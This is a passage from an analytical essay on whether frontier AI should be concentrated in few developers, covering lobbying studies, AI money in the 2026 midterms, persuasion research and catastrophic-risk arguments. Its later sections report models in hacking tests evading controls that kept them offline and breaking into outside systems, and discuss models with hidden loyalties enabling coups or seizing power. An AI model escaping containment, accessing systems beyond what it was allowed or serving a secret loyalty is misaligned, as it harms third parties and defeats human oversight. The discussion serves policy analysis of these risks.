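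Abiri goes much further, proposing that citizens draft a constitution for AI through public hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to train every frontier model in their jurisdiction on that constitution. He calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that training a model on written principles works as well as developers claim.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about a kind of democracy that looks for the majority's values and pushes minorities to go along with them. The historian has particular reason to share that worry, because most people might vote to keep models away from extremist propaganda. If every developer had to follow the same constitution, she would have a vote on the rules, but none of the five companies could change its policy to make an exception for her.

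A legislature could avoid some of this by specifying which lawful uses companies must allow and which they must refuse, letting each company decide the rest, and giving users an appeal to someone the company does not employ. Every company might still turn the historian away, but she could then take her case to an independent reviewer or ask her representative to change the law.

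## How economic power becomes political influence

One objection to concentrated private control of frontier AI is that it gives a few companies far more influence over democratic lawmaking than an ordinary citizen has. A citizen can ask her representative to change the law, but OpenAI and Anthropic can also hire lobbyists, pay for election advertising and decide which country gets their next data centre.

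1. Concentration makes a few companies rich and leaves governments and citizens in need of what they sell.
2. Companies can turn that wealth and that need into influence over the law.
3. Their influence leaves citizens with much less than equal control over the laws that bind them.
4. Citizens have a claim to roughly equal control, even if the companies use their influence well.
5. So concentration is objectionable, whatever it does to prices.

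The fourth premise is plausible only if it allows some differences in influence. A newspaper columnist sways more votes than her readers do, but they can consider her argument and reject it. They have no such chance when a donation buys someone a private meeting with a senator.

The fourth premise would count against even a benevolent supplier that lobbied only for wise laws. If the supplier stayed out of politics altogether, the complaint would be about influence it could use but doesn't, which is the issue in the dispute between Pettit and Carter over the kind master. Most of the disagreement, however, is about the first two premises. Rich people and companies have political influence in competitive industries too, so the argument needs evidence that concentration increases that influence.

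### Lobbying and market concentration

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, looked for that evidence in nearly a million records of lobbying of the US federal government between 1999 and 2017. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index of concentration is 2,500 when four companies have 25% each and 10,000 when there is a monopoly. McCarty and Shahshahani calculated it separately for sales and lobbying spending in each sector of the economy. If the companies that dominate a market also come to dominate its lobbying, sectors with concentrated sales should also have concentrated lobbying.

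They found no such pattern in the 12 sectors they had data for. The estimated relationship was negative, though often too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Concentrated sectors did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying either.

When a publicly traded company's revenue grows by 1%, its lobbying spending grows by about 0.7%, and the four largest companies in a sector respond to growth almost exactly as the others do. A company that doubles its revenue therefore multiplies its lobbying spending by about 1.6 (2^0.7), so lobbying takes up a smaller share of its revenue than before. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 that lobbied most.

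Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, covered the same years but studied mergers. If two companies each spend $200,000 a year on lobbying and then merge, they treat the two as one unit spending $400,000 even before the merger, and record an increase only if the merged company spends more than that. They built about 12,000 such units from over 15,000 companies, and allowed for changes in revenue.

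Cowgill and colleagues found that after an average merger, the companies spent about $140,000 more a year on lobbying. The merger may not have caused that increase, since a company that expects trouble in Washington might both merge and hire lobbyists. Because mergers come in waves, they could also predict each company's mergers from the sectors it had started out in and how common mergers later became there. This second method gave a larger estimate, about $300,000 a year. Across the two methods, the increase was about 15% to 35% of what merging companies typically spent on lobbying. Campaign contributions rose by much less, perhaps $8,000 to $20,000 a year, and that increase was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

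Cowgill and colleagues argue that competitors who win a favourable regulation lose part of the gain by competing with each other. After a merger they keep more of it, so lobbying becomes more profitable. The data fit this account fairly well, since the increase in lobbying was larger when the merging companies were big and when they came from the same industry. The researchers found little sign that companies were lobbying to get the merger itself approved.

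The two studies seem to contradict each other, but both can be right. Here are two invented industries:

| Industry | Companies | Regulation | Lobbying before a merger | Lobbying after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift manufacturers | 3, then 2 | Light | $2 million | $2.3 million |
| Private clinics | 400 | Heavy | $30 million | No merger |

The lift manufacturers' lobbying rises by 15% after their merger. But a comparison of the two industries shows that the concentrated one lobbies far less, because it has less to gain from a change in the law. Hovenkamp reconciles the studies in much the same way. He notes that America's estate agents work in an extremely unconcentrated market, yet their trade association was the second-biggest lobbyist of the period.

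The studies also differ in what they measure. McCarty and Shahshahani measure how evenly spending is spread across an industry's lobbyists, while Cowgill and colleagues measure how much companies spend. After a merger, trade associations in the same industry also spent more, by roughly $150,000 to $210,000 every six months. Total spending can rise without becoming more concentrated if everyone in an industry spends more on lobbying.

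McCarty and Shahshahani also followed sectors over time, which might have picked up the effect of mergers. But their market concentration figures came from a census taken every five years, and they had none for manufacturing or retail as a whole. An effect of a few hundred thousand dollars could easily go undetected in such data.

The merger result is also tentative, because it comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed and whose conclusion describes the findings as "far from conclusive". Moshary and Slattery, who study car dealers, point out that a third factor could raise both concentration and lobbying, or that companies with good lobbyists may grow faster.

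Neither study measures how much influence citizens have relative to business as a whole. Businesses accounted for 87% of American lobbying spending in 2019, according to figures that Cowgill and colleagues cite. If a thousand companies shared that spending evenly, lobbying would look pluralistic, but a citizen without a lobbyist would be no better off. The figure supports an objection to business influence in general more than an objection to concentration, because it might stay the same if every large company broke up.

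The record of the technology companies also suggests that a company needs a reason to lobby as well as the money. Google spent nothing on federal lobbying before 2003, but by 2011 it spent more on it than any other big technology company. Apple, often the richest of them, lobbied rather little throughout.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies gained a reason to seek political influence when American states began to pass AI laws. The companies' backers spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through two networks of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

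Leading the Future wants light federal rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Public First wants stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results shortly after the vote on 3 November:

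| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were in safe seats, so its success rate is less impressive than it looks. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Money can hardly change who wins a safe seat. It may make the winner more willing to take the donor's call, but we cannot tell from the election results whether it does.

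The AI networks fought hardest over New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, sought the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and in June he lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher also had $10 million of help from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, so it is unclear whether Leading the Future's spending decided the race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against reading the result as a simple success for AI money.

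Bores worried more about the effect on other lawmakers, warning that the spending would deter them (Newsday, 2026). Election results would not show whether a state legislator had dropped an AI bill because she saw the advertisements against Bores. But Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who each wrote a major state AI law, won seats in Congress with Public First's support. If the spending was meant to frighten off regulators, those victories will have undone some of its effect.

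They also suggest that competition between companies can protect political equality to some extent. Bores had $15 million of support because AI's backers disagreed about regulation. If the people behind Leading the Future had controlled the whole industry, he would have faced the $8 million with far less help. But competition offers this protection only on questions where the companies disagree. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, and the groups on the side of voters who wanted less of it were much smaller. One of these groups, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, and both lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

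Much of the money also came from rich individuals rather than the companies. Breaking OpenAI in two would leave Brockman with shares in both halves and just as much money to give. Elon Musk, the largest donor, spent over $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that $205 million of it went to Texas, where his Senate candidate lost. Large donors often failed to get the results they paid for, so the argument that concentration buys elections looks weak on this evidence. The argument that very rich people get a hearing that other citizens do not is stronger, but it applies to Musk's fortune whether or not his AI company has competitors.

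### Leverage without lobbying

A company can influence a government without spending anything on politics. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials need businesses to invest, because voters punish governments for lost jobs. Officials therefore avoid laws that would scare investors, often before anyone asks them to.

This kind of influence does not require concentration. Ten thousand small firms that each postpone an investment can hurt a government as badly as one large firm can. But a large firm can also make a threat by naming the clause it opposes and announcing what it will do if the clause becomes law.

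In February 2021, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users in protest at a bill to make it pay publishers. Within a week the government had agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook restored the news a few days later. Its parent company, Meta, began blocking news in Canada over a similar law in 2023, but did not get what it wanted as quickly.

The AI cases are less clear. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and in 2024 the EU adopted the Act with rules for general-purpose models like OpenAI's. The threat may have softened those rules, but there is no way to tell from the outcome, because companies and governments were lobbying over the same clauses.

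California came closer to what Lindblom describes. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, Wiener's safety bill for the largest AI models. OpenAI had warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, noting in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost even when they posed little risk. A year later he signed a lighter law, also written by Wiener. Fear of losing the industry could explain these events, but so could heavy lobbying or honest disagreement about the bill. Telling these explanations apart would require private documents, or a comparison of many governments that differ mainly in how much they need the companies.

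Governments also have leverage over AI companies. When the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off its newest models in June 2026, Anthropic objected but complied the same day. A government that can do this to a leading developer is in no obvious danger from it. Kenya or Portugal would be in a much weaker position, since neither can give orders to an American company's head office, and losing their customers would barely affect the company.

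Even at home, AI investment may be worth less to a politician than Lindblom would expect, because a governor gains little by attracting a data centre that her voters have organised to stop. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of American voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in how they voted in November, amid a widespread backlash against new data centres.

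In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a more extreme scenario. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, which the companies use to buy up other industries until a few of them supply much of the world's cognitive work. They could then paralyze a country, as a general strike does, by denying it access to the systems it runs on. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic, and says it depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading models. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so a country that was cut off could for now replace most of what it had lost, if it had the chips to run them.

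The second premise is therefore plausible for leverage, which technology companies have used successfully at least once. But there is no public case of a government giving up an AI law because it could not do without one company's model.

### What people read and believe

Companies could also influence the law by changing what voters think. The argument about domination depends on what AI companies could do to people's beliefs if they tried, and there is now some evidence about this. In experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers, people discussed a political issue with an AI model, and on average their opinions shifted towards the side the model argued for.

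These results are about AI in general, whoever owns it. If every party, charity and tobacco company can use equally persuasive AI, each becomes more effective but none gains an advantage over the others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that training and prompting a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did. A campaign could therefore get much of the effect from an open-weight model, without help from the leading companies.

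The leading companies do have an advantage in their audience. Hundreds of millions of people already ask their assistants about the news, and a campaign would have to find those people and talk them into a conversation. Small effects add up over an audience of that size. If an assistant reaches some share of the voters and persuades a few of them to switch from one of two candidates to the other,

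change in the winning margin = share of voters reached × share of those who switch × 2

Each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. An assistant that reached 40% of voters and switched one in a hundred of them would move the margin by 0.8 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. If five companies each reached 8% of voters and leaned in different directions, most of the effect would cancel out. The best reason to think concentration matters here is that a single company's bias would reach all of these voters with nothing to offset it.

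The calculation assumes that an assistant can shift people's views while they use it for something else, which is different from persuading them in a conversation about politics. An experiment published in 2023 by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues comes closer to that situation. People wrote a short post about whether social media was good for society, using an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. It is unclear whether such a shift would last until polling day.

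A company that used its chatbot to influence politics would also have to avoid being caught. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. One edit had altered what a very large number of people read, which shows how little effort such a change takes once someone has access. But users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy. A slight bias in an assistant's summaries of two candidates' tax plans would be much harder to spot, and outside researchers would need to compare thousands of answers to prove it.

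### Hovenkamp's objections

Hovenkamp shares the worry that a small number of wealthy people and businesses have too much political influence, but he argues that antitrust law should not address it. His first reason is that the evidence linking concentration to influence is thin, and the lobbying studies make that hard to dispute.

The Sling, a website sympathetic to the antimonopoly movement, replies that many of the ways companies exert influence rarely appear in lobbying disclosures, so the disclosures may miss a real connection. No lobbying report would have recorded Facebook's blackout in Australia, for example. But this reply only explains why the evidence might be missing. Someone who wants to break up a company on these grounds still has to give a reason to think that hidden influence grows with concentration.

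Hovenkamp also thinks that protecting democracy gives judges no standard to apply. "How many breakups are necessary to safeguard our democracy?" he asks, and compares the question to counting angels on a pinhead. Antimonopolists answer that judges would never have to decide it. A legislature could adopt clear rules to protect democracy, such as a ban on mergers above a certain size, and judges would only have to apply them. Road safety justifies a speed limit in the same way, but the judge considers only how fast the driver was going. This answers the worry about judges, but the legislature would still have to choose the size, without anything like the accident figures that can inform a speed limit.

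His third objection is that antitrust is the wrong tool. He argues that a country worried about lobbying and donations should regulate those activities, just as a city with a problem of speeding outside a school should enforce the speed limit there rather than ban every car that can go faster than 25 miles an hour. Cowgill and colleagues, in a summary of their research for VoxEU, regard the two kinds of law as complementary and suggest that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account.

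Hovenkamp's analogy works well for Brockman's $25 million but fits the other two channels poorly. Campaign finance law cannot stop a company from withdrawing its service from a country whose laws it dislikes, or from adjusting what its assistant tells voters, because neither involves a donation. Other laws might address these channels more directly than a breakup would, for instance by requiring long notice before a withdrawal, but "regulate the political activity" is too general a proposal to show how.

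In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' independent election spending, and it has rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to make others' relatively louder. Antimonopolists argue that since the Court will not let Congress limit this spending, Congress should limit the size of companies instead. Hovenkamp replies that the Court would probably recognize an antitrust rule with the same purpose as a way around its rulings. He may be right about a rule that Congress openly aimed at political influence, but a general limit on mergers that also had economic justifications and applied to companies that never lobby would be harder to challenge as a restriction on speech.

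His last objection is that a breakup might not reduce political influence. Competitors cannot legally agree on prices, but they have a right to petition the government together, which the Supreme Court has protected since the 1960s under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine. If the government split one AI company into ten, the ten could form a trade association, as the far more numerous estate agents have, and lobby with the same combined budget.

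The traditional reply, which the law professor Tim Wu takes from the economist Mancur Olson, is that ten companies find it harder to act together than one does to act alone, because each would like the others to pay. McCarty and Shahshahani tested this and found no sign that concentrated industries spend a larger share of revenue on lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues, however, found that mergers raise lobbying, which supports the reply. AI companies, at least, have shown that they can disagree, and ten of them might well fund opposite sides, as happened in Manhattan.

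The right to lobby together does not cover every kind of pressure. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. They were free to campaign together for higher fees, but their joint refusal to work was an illegal boycott. Ten AI companies that agreed to withhold their models until a government raised the price it paid would be subject to the same rule. A single company that controlled the best model could withhold it without anyone's agreement, and in most circumstances antitrust law would allow this.

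## Catastrophic-risk arguments for and against concentration

The benevolent supplier never causes a disaster, so the four complaints about it do not depend on how likely disasters are. Catastrophic-risk arguments do. They start from a very large harm, such as a seizure of power or mass casualties, and ask whether having few AI developers makes it more or less likely:

effect of concentration = (chance of catastrophe with few developers − chance with many) × size of the harm

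If a catastrophe would do enough harm, a difference of one percentage point between its chance under one developer and its chance under many may outweigh every other consideration about how the industry is organised. But no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so people have to estimate both chances from models, analogies and smaller accidents. The estimates also support opposite policies, because some catastrophes are more likely with one developer and others with many.

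### Orders that people can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this check.

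1. Seizing power now takes the cooperation of many people, who may refuse.
2. AI could become good enough to do those people's work, including the work of soldiers.
3. Developers could build AI systems that obey one person, openly or in secret.
4. Only a few people, mainly heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, would decide whom the systems obey.
5. So a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy.

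Concentration matters mostly for the fourth premise. If many groups had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check, and rival developers would have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in someone else's model. If one developer were far ahead of everyone else, it might be the only one able to inspect its own models.

Power can also become concentrated inside a company. Developers use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI also takes over AI research, few employees may know what the newest models can do. Forethought therefore thinks this danger is serious even with several equally capable companies. When it wrote, companies did not have to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A California law passed later in 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk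 from internal use.

The third premise is open to doubt, because developers can also train models to refuse, as Anthropic does with Claude. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But soldiers decide separately, while copies of one model will mostly do the same thing, so one secret change in training could stop all of them from refusing. A plotter who doubts the AI's loyalty has a reason to hold back. Forethought warns that if he trusts it wrongly, the AI systems may take power from him after the coup.

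For an AI-enabled coup to happen, AI has to become capable enough, institutions have to adopt it without adequate safeguards, someone has to attempt a coup, and the attempt has to succeed. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of a coup is about 6%. At 20% each, it is 0.16%. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no figure, and it thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. The extreme rarity of coups in mature democracies is a poor guide here, because the argument is that whatever makes them rare may disappear.

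### Governments that no longer need workers

People could also lose power without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who pay taxes and can strike or rebel. That reason would be much weaker if AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work.

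Big projects also require their leaders to win over many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a small group could carry out a project on that scale without persuading anyone that it was a good idea.

Governments that depend on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison, and many of them are autocratic. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue, although Norway's oil never replaced its workers.

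This argument is less closely tied to concentration than the argument about coups. If ten thousand companies sold AI that could do everyone's job, workers would still lose the power to strike. Concentration does affect who receives the income from AI. People who owned shares in those companies would keep some economic power after losing their wages.

This argument depends on AI replacing most human work, and forecasts of that vary widely. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but their date for automating all human occupations was 2116. The two questions sound almost alike, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. Forecasts have generally moved earlier since. They don't cover the argument's next step, from losing wages to losing political influence, which people could resist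 while they still have votes.

### Power that nobody can take back

In the worst outcome raised by the catastrophic-risk argument, AI could prevent a dictator from dying, losing allies, or being outgrown by foreign rivals, any of which can end a dictatorship. Franco, for example, ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and the country had a democratic constitution three years later.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a concentration of power extreme only if it has three features:

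- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power.
- They use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An AI company that became extremely rich but left everyone's rights intact would meet only the first condition. A group that used AI to stage a coup but lost power within two years would meet the first two.

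Stead and Hobbs describe several ways AI could make a ruler's control last. A ruler with loyal AI systems needs no generals or ministers who might turn on him. If machines do the work and the policing, the population can put little pressure on him by refusing to cooperate. A growing lead in AI could stop other countries from catching up, and systems trained on the ruler's values could keep applying them after his death.

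A well-meaning ruler would solve only part of the problem, because the ruler's moral blind spots could become permanent policy. 80,000 Hours gives the blind spots of the Victorians and the Romans as examples. It concedes that a perfectly secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents, and that ordinary people might live in great material comfort. It gives these points little weight, partly because people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits.

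The argument depends on the probability that a regime run by AI could keep the same aims for centuries, and that probability is the least known of all. Every past regime has changed or fallen, but none could copy its officials, as a regime run by AI could. Supporters say that even a small chance justifies a great deal of effort because the harm would last so long. They may be right, but any estimate of that chance is close to a guess.

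### Many systems with one flaw

Concentration could also lead to an unintended catastrophe. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each model has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that shuts it down for a week.

| Arrangement | Average number of hospitals affected a year | Chance of at least one shutdown | Chance that all 100 shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use one model | 1 | 1% | 1% |
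| Ten unrelated models, ten hospitals each | 1 | 9.6% | Practically zero |

The average number of hospitals affected is the same, but with one model the failures are rarer and much larger. That is worse only if harm grows faster than the number of hospitals affected at once, as it probably would here, because patients can go to the other ninety hospitals when only ten have trouble.

A fault in one company's software can affect many organisations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world. Most of the affected organisations recovered within days. Forethought worries about a case that would be harder to undo, in which a government and its armed forces get all their AI from one developer and every system has the same security flaw or hidden loyalty.

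Forethought proposes buying from several independent suppliers. It adds that this would not help much if all of them had used one developer's AI to design their products, much as ten AI companies that rent from the same cloud can all lose service when it fails.

The chance of a shared failure is fairly well known for ordinary software because outages happen often and engineers investigate them. No comparable record exists for hidden flaws in an AI that runs an army. A single model might also be safer than any one of ten models if its developer could spend ten times as much on security as each of the ten developers could.

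### The racing model

The main argument for having fewer developers is that competition makes them careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

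score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second number, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability would. If μ is 4, it helps only a quarter as much.

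Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller

More teams mean less safety because a team with more rivals sees less danger in its own carelessness. A small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra danger comes from its own AI only if it wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams.

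The results also depend on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 4 | 12% | 27% |

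Extra teams usually raise the danger, except in the fifth row, where capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Frontier AI looks most like the rows in which everyone's capability is known, since companies can test one another's released models, though not unreleased ones. In those rows the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A winner with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions, and adding a team narrows the average lead. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February 2026, when it decided it would no longer pause without a significant lead.

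The model assumes that precautions always slow development and that the first AI determines the whole outcome. But competition could make developers more careful if customers prefer safe products or rivals look for faults in one another's systems. The model also counts every AI that works as intended as a success, even if an executive uses it to take over a country, so we cannot use it to judge whether racing is worse than concentrated power.

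The chance of disaster in a real race depends on how much developers gain by neglecting safety and how badly they want to beat one another. Nobody has measured either for AI, so the model's percentages are not forecasts, but it does give a reason to expect more danger when more teams compete.

### Dangerous capabilities in more hands

Some AI capabilities could kill many people if the wrong person got hold of them, such as help with making a biological weapon. If each holder of such a capability independently has a chance *q* of misusing it or letting it leak in a given year, then with *n* holders

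chance of at least one misuse or leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1%, the yearly chance of misuse is about 3% with three holders and 63% with a hundred. Real holders differ, and a government laboratory is less likely to misuse a capability than a terrorist group is.

However, the number of people who hold a capability depends on how developers release their models, not just on how many developers there are. Five developers that screen their customers may give it to very few people, far fewer than one developer that publishes its model for anyone with the hardware to run. Caution at the leading companies also gives defenders only about half a year to repair their systems before open-weight models catch up in hacking.

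Forethought proposes a middle course between limiting frontier AI to one holder and giving it to everyone. It recommends sharing AI hacking abilities first with the people who protect critical systems, and giving auditors, company boards and legislators from different parties access to powerful planning and strategy tools. This would make a seizure of power harder without giving the public the most dangerous abilities.

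The likelihood of misuse depends on whether someone who wants to cause mass harm can get the capability, use it and defeat the defences. Real attacks provide growing evidence about hacking, but there is no comparable record for engineered pandemics, so experts have to estimate each step separately.

A large number of developers may also be harder to inspect than a few. Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model above some level of capability, and that inspectors have a 95% chance of judging any one developer correctly. If errors are independent, the inspectors will judge every developer correctly 77% of the time when there are five, but only 36% of the time when there are twenty. The 95% is invented, and the real figure depends partly on tools that do not exist yet. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND has urged the United States to build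 technology for verifying possible AI agreements.

Inspection could be difficult even with only one developer. There would be a single set of computers to check, but perhaps nobody outside the project would understand its models well enough to check them.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A model can therefore harm people outside a company even if the company has never let them use it.

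Other break-ins happened during tests by Irregular, an Israeli company that AI developers hire to evaluate their models. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, this happened in May, after a bug in the test environment gave Gemini internet access. The model guessed some passwords and found others in a public list. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

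Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regards the breaches at all four developers as one issue. OpenAI has said that its incident with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face one, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

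The failures at four companies might have had only two causes, the problem at Irregular and the one in OpenAI's own tests, which weakens them as evidence that more developers mean more accidents. The companies had trained their models separately but hired the same contractor, so for this kind of accident they were much less independent than their number suggests.

The break-ins do not show that a single developer would have been safer, since it could also have hired Irregular and run into the same bug. They also do not show that racing was to blame, because although competition may have led the companies to test in a hurry, a contractor can make a mistake when nobody is rushing. Without knowing how many similar tests passed without incident, we cannot calculate how often such break-ins happen, let alone how often one would become a catastrophe.

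Having several developers might at least make it harder to keep an accident quiet, but the evidence is mixed. Irregular told all four companies in late July, and they informed the public separately. Google did so last, about seven weeks later. It may have spoken up because its rivals had, or because it had finished its own investigation.

### One Western project or several

Some in the United States, including a congressional commission, have called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI that would bring the country's leading developers together. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several without relying on the analogy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the work people can.

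A single project would end the race among Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling America's computers could give the United States a longer lead and so more time for precautions. But China might respond by speeding up its own work, and slowing down would be politically hard for a project founded to beat China.

Concentration could also improve or weaken security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a far more attractive target for spies.

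Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no competitor to force it to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can closely control one project more easily than five. For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain.

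The guess depends partly on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and said it had not modelled the trade-off. Suppose that a single project would cut this risk by a quarter but add three percentage points to the chance that someone seizes power, and that both outcomes are equally bad:

| Chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI | Risk removed | Risk added | Overall |
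|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 points | 3 points | 1 point worse |
| 20% | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points better |

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Suppose, hypothetically, that a single project would cut this risk by a quarter but add three percentage points of other catastrophic risk. Someone who put the extinction risk at 20% could favour the project because it would cut that risk by five points, while someone who put it at 8% could oppose the project because it would cut it by only two, even if they agreed about everything else. Neither estimate comes from a count of past cases.

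Forethought also thinks that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. A single project could have strong outside checks, and regulators could require several companies to get approval before training much more capable models.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tries to design a single project that no country could use to rule the others. A coalition of democracies would have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so it could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

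The author has since become more hesitant about the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve itself will produce only a modest burst of progress, and that companies will learn to control their models because doing so is profitable. If he is right about both, there would be less danger for a monopoly to prevent, but giving so much power to one project would still be dangerous.

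## Where the two kinds of argument agree and where they conflict

Someone who objects to a single AI developer because nobody controls it has an ally in someone who fears that it will seize power. The alliance may end if it turns out that the single developer would prevent more disasters than it caused. Here is how the complaints about dependence, domination, rule-making and political influence compare with catastrophic-risk arguments:

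| Question | The four complaints | Catastrophic-risk arguments |
|---|---|---|
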